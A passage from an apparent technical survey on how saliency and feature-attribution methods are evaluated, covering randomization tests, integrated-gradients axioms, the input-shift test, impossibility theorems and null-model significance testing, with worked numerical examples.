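| Another output class | none, but the question is different | change, unless both scores depend on the same pixels | the map isn't about the class |
| Rewritten network, same function | none | stay the same | the scores depend on how someone built the network |
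| Shifted input, compensating bias | none | stay the same, if the baseline shifts too | the scores depend on how someone coded the input |

Much of the dispute over randomization concerns the exceptions in the third column. An experimenter needs evidence from outside the map to know whether a random network responds to the same object as a trained one. If the network is instead rewritten in a form that provably computes the same function, the map should stay the same. Any difference beyond rounding error is then a failure, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a threshold.

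The last two rows hold for attributions, which are meant to show how inputs contribute to an output. Sparse autoencoders, probes and causal alignments are used to describe what happens inside a network. Two networks can compute the same function by different algorithms, and descriptions of those algorithms should differ too.

### Two axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of mixed up faults of the attribution method with faults of the network and side effects of altering the data. They built integrated gradients to satisfy two requirements:

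- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.

They later add a counterpart to sensitivity, under which a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity wherever the function is flat at the input, as in the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Guided backpropagation violates it for the same reason, since it passes no signal back through an inactive unit.

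Networks usually have more weights than they need, so training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. The argument for implementation invariance is that attribution scores shouldn't depend on which of these weights training happens to reach. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores that violate this axiom may carry information about the architecture.

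Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as an example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is below 1, both networks return 0. Otherwise ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the two networks agree everywhere. At the input (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores for that input are as follows.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
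|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions 3 and −1. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes on the contributions 2 and −1 in full. LRP also scores the two networks differently.

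Guided backpropagation also violates this axiom. The function S = x can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −1, guided backpropagation gives x a score of 1 in the first version but 0 in the second, because the only active unit in the second version receives a negative signal, which the method discards.

Judging methods by the axioms gives different results from the randomization tests. The gradient passes Adebayo and colleagues' tests but violates the sensitivity axiom. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, even though it keeps information about the class. A method that outputs noise seeded with the network's weights passes the randomization tests, but it violates implementation invariance because the noise changes when the network is rewritten to compute the same function with different weights.

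The axioms allow more than one answer, though. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley values give (½, ½), because neither feature raises the output alone. Both methods satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

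### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a test in which the input changes but the network's computation doesn't. They add a fixed vector m to every input and subtract its effect from the constant b in the first layer:

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every unit then has the same value as before. For example, if w = (2, 1), x = (1, 1) and b = 0, and we shift the input by m = (1, 0), the new constant is −2.

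| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline stays at (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moves to (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Gradient times input doubles the score of x₁ although the prediction has not changed. The scores now sum to 5 instead of 3 because the −2 is part of the constant, which the method does not attribute to any feature.

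Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on an MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.3 percent, shifting the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both ranges. Gradient times input, one version of LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. After the shift, the white strokes of a digit have the value 0 and the background has −1, so multiplying by the input erases the digit and keeps the background.

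They also showed how someone could abuse this. Because the gradient g stays the same, someone can choose m to make g × (x + m) equal any picture. They used a hand-drawn cat.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison is unfair to integrated gradients, because the zero baseline stays fixed while the images shift. When the baseline shifts by the same amount, the maps don't change. The objection follows from an older axiom, affine scale invariance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates the axiom with temperature, whose attribution score shouldn't depend on whether the data are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the cost-sharing rule underlying integrated gradients satisfies the axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) specifies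 that the guarantee requires adjusting the model, the input and the baseline together.

This reply is correct for integrated gradients. In the shifted coding, 0 means white instead of black, so a user who keeps the zero baseline now compares the input with a white image instead of a black one. The reply doesn't apply to gradient times input, which has no baseline to move and always treats 0 as absence.

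But moving the baseline requires knowing how the data shifted. Kindermans and colleagues found that defining black as the smallest pixel value in the data works for a uniform shift, since this value moves with the images. It fails if the shift is a checkered pattern, which then shows up in the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly treats dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unreported or present their scores as the only right ones.

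Passing the test proves little, because PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation both pass even though they ignore the later layers. PatternAttribution passes even with the checkered pattern because it estimates its reference from the data, and guided backpropagation passes because it uses only the weights and which units are active.

### What good scores can't tell a user

Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, and its scores change when the model's weights change, at least if the scores keep their signs. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using it to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and is linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. This includes SHAP, a family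 of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values.

When a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal the change in output, S(1) − S(0), regardless of the outputs in between. Suppose that model A's output rises at a constant rate from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, and keeps rising at that rate. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 3 at x = 0.75 and then falls at a constant rate, reaching 2 at x = 1 and continuing down. Both get a score of 2, but increasing x to 1.1 raises A's output to 2.2 and lowers B's to 1.6. A loan applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether a higher value would help.

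The same thing can happen with many features. If a model sums separate functions of its features, integrated gradients assigns each feature the change in that feature's function, and any of these functions can have a hidden bend like B's.

The theorem covers a user who must decide from the scores which of two things is true, for example whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. In the worst case, the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include functions with such bends, and neural networks easily meet this condition. It also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about, because otherwise the score could already contain the answer.

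These are worst cases, and a real network may be much smoother than model B. But someone who sees only the scores can't check whether it is.

The theorem leaves several options open. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, +2 for A and −4 for B. The problem doesn't arise if the model is linear, because a linear model has no bends. A user with access to the model can answer the applicant's question by evaluating B at 1 and at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is well defined, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem by claiming that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The proof doesn't apply to methods that don't satisfy completeness, such as the gradient.

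### When an output is evidence of learning

A map that outlines a bird is evidence that the network learned to recognize birds only if the outline would be less likely without that learning. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(map | learned) / P(map | null model)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method outlines the bird for 95 percent of networks that have learned to recognize birds and for 90 percent of untrained ones. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. For someone who started at even odds, seeing the outline should raise the probability that the network has learned to recognize birds from 50 percent to 51 percent. If the method outlined the bird for only 5 percent of untrained networks, the ratio would be 19 and the probability would rise to 95 percent.

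If a saliency map is equally probable whether a claim about the model is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the map is not evidence for the claim, however convincing it looks. Features from random language models also get high description scores, so a high score is likewise not evidence that a feature was learned.

However, each observation about a map has its own ratio. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of the object survives randomization but the signs of the scores don't, so the outline may have a ratio close to 1 while the pattern of signs has a much higher one. This explains part of the disagreement about similarity measures, since some people compare absolute scores and others compare signed scores, which are different observations.

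The ratio also depends on the alternative. In another example with invented numbers, a developer could use either of two imaginary methods to find out whether a trained network recognizes huskies by the dog or by the snow.

| How often the map highlights the dog | Network relies on the dog | Network relies on the snow | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Method B | 80% | 20% | 80% |

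Method A easily distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, so it passes the randomization test. But its ratio for dog against snow is 90/90 = 1, so it is useless to this developer. Method B fails the randomization test, but its ratio for dog against snow, the comparison this developer needs, is 80/20 = 4. Real methods are less extreme, but the example shows how guided backpropagation could do badly under randomization and still help to find a hospital tag. The developer already knows that the network is trained, so the right null model is one that relies on the snow.

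### Findings as statistical inferences

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that researchers should routinely test interpretability findings against null models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

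Méloux and colleagues deliberately repeated the mistake with a BERT language model with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from movie reviews and looked for components of its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, though a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. They see a harder problem in results that are far above chance but no better than those from a random network.

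Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomized copies of the network as well. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the usual formula for such a test gives

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With B random copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. In an invented example, a probe reaches 84 percent accuracy on the trained network and between 74 and 81 percent on 20 random ones, with an average of 78. Then p is 1/21, about 0.048, and training can account for only 6 of the 34 points by which the probe beats guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied their test to probes, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller.

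Besides random weights, the proposed null models include networks with a single randomized block, shuffled labels, randomly rotated activations and checkpoints from partway through training. Several of these require no more than one pass through the network, so the approach is feasible for large models.

For saliency maps, a significance test against random networks would add little by itself. All ten attribution methods that Hedström and colleagues tested react to randomization in some way, so most would get a small p-value, even if their maps were wrong. Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing dead-salmon results "a low bar". Reporting the size of the difference over several random networks is more useful, measured by the maps' accuracy where possible, as with the chest X-rays.

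They see a deeper problem in findings that beat every null model but have rivals that do so equally well. In their formal version, an explanation e has to answer questions q about the network, and its quality is its average error:

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer according to e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. A task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, choosing one is arbitrary, and more data of the same kind won't help. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them in that case. They suspect that most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, partly because networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behavior.

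Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting the size of probes or adding random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is their answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without statistics. They exempt exploratory work and studies of what users understand from their demands.

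### Equally accurate models

An explanation is harder to test by comparing the trained model with another equally accurate one than with a random network, which can't do the task. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models, and complete. Suppose two models predict house prices equally well, but one relies more on floor area and the other on the number of rooms. A single ranking that puts one of these features first is wrong about one of the models. Separate rankings are unstable because the order depends on which model the developer happened to get. A ranking that ties the two features is incomplete.

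An explanation of a single model should differ between these two models, so the instability is a fault only if the explanation is meant to be about house prices. In that case, the scores of a single model are poor evidence.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used similarly accurate models to test explanations without knowing the correct ones. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then changed single features and checked whether the models' outputs moved as implied by the scores from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input.

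| Expectation (percentage of violations) | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the output more than the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Models with different top features differ in sensitivity to match | 76 | 72 | 66 | too few cases |
| Low-scoring features have no noticeable effect | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
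| Effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

Both methods violate the first expectation less often than random scores would, which is about half the time, so their scores contain real information about the models. The third row requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's. If the scores were unrelated to sensitivity, this would hold for both models about a quarter of the time, giving a violation rate of about 75 percent. The observed rates are close to that. When SHAP gives different top features for two equally accurate models, we can therefore infer almost nothing from the difference about how the models behave.

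LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. This might mean that one feature dominates or that LIME fails to show differences between models, and Spieker and colleagues do not determine which. They used only 50 test inputs per dataset. All the models that were accurate enough to keep used decision trees, so the results may not apply to neural networks.

### Reporting checklists

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that every study using attributions should report. The first seven cover the model and the output to be explained, the features and how the map displays them, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied, and the approximation error and random seeds. The last three are the result of a randomization test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses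 that apply.

Several of these items would have helped in the dispute over saliency maps. The display item covers whether the scores are signed or absolute, which was the core of Sundararajan and Taly's objection to the workshop paper. The baseline item would have revealed the shifted zero in Kindermans and colleagues' test.

The item on randomization is too loose, however. Either of Adebayo and colleagues' tests satisfies it, and one of the model answers reads only "sanity-check pass under cascading randomization", which omits the similarity measure, the threshold and the number of random networks. The survey's own table shows the risk. It marks gradient times input as passing both tests, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that the result depends on whether one looks at the signs. Méloux and colleagues' reporting list fills part of this gap by including explicit null models, a measure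 of uncertainty and the scope of the claim.

### A minimum set of tests

Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreed protocol for evaluating explanations, and the three camps in the dispute over randomization haven't jointly proposed one. Although their conclusions differ, all three accept that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model, so all would reject an edge detector, whose output depends only on the image. None treats passing a randomization test as proof that a map is right.

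They differ on what else to require. Adebayo and colleagues would apply both randomization tests whenever a task depends on the model or the training data. Yona and Greenfeld would want results for each task, including constructed ones. Binder and colleagues would use randomization only to check whether the map changes, and would judge its quality by covering parts of the image.

All three camps should accept a test that asks for a map of another class, since it needs no random network. The image should contain both objects, such as a dog and a cat, so that the two classes clearly depend on different pixels. A second candidate test randomizes only the last layers and uses signed scores, several random draws and a second trained network as a control. Binder and colleagues give reasons to expect some similarity there, so only a map that stays practically the same should count as a failure.

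The camps would still disagree about a method that gives similar maps for a trained and a random network on the user's own images but passes a test on a constructed task. Adebayo and colleagues' reasoning implies that the user should reject the method for those images, while Yona and Greenfeld's implies that both networks may really respond to the same object. An experimenter can find out by following Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query the networks directly. The experimenter covers the object, then an equally large piece of background, and compares how much each network's output changes. If the object matters more than the background to both networks, a faithful method should produce similar maps. If it matters more only to the trained network, the method's map for the random network is wrong.
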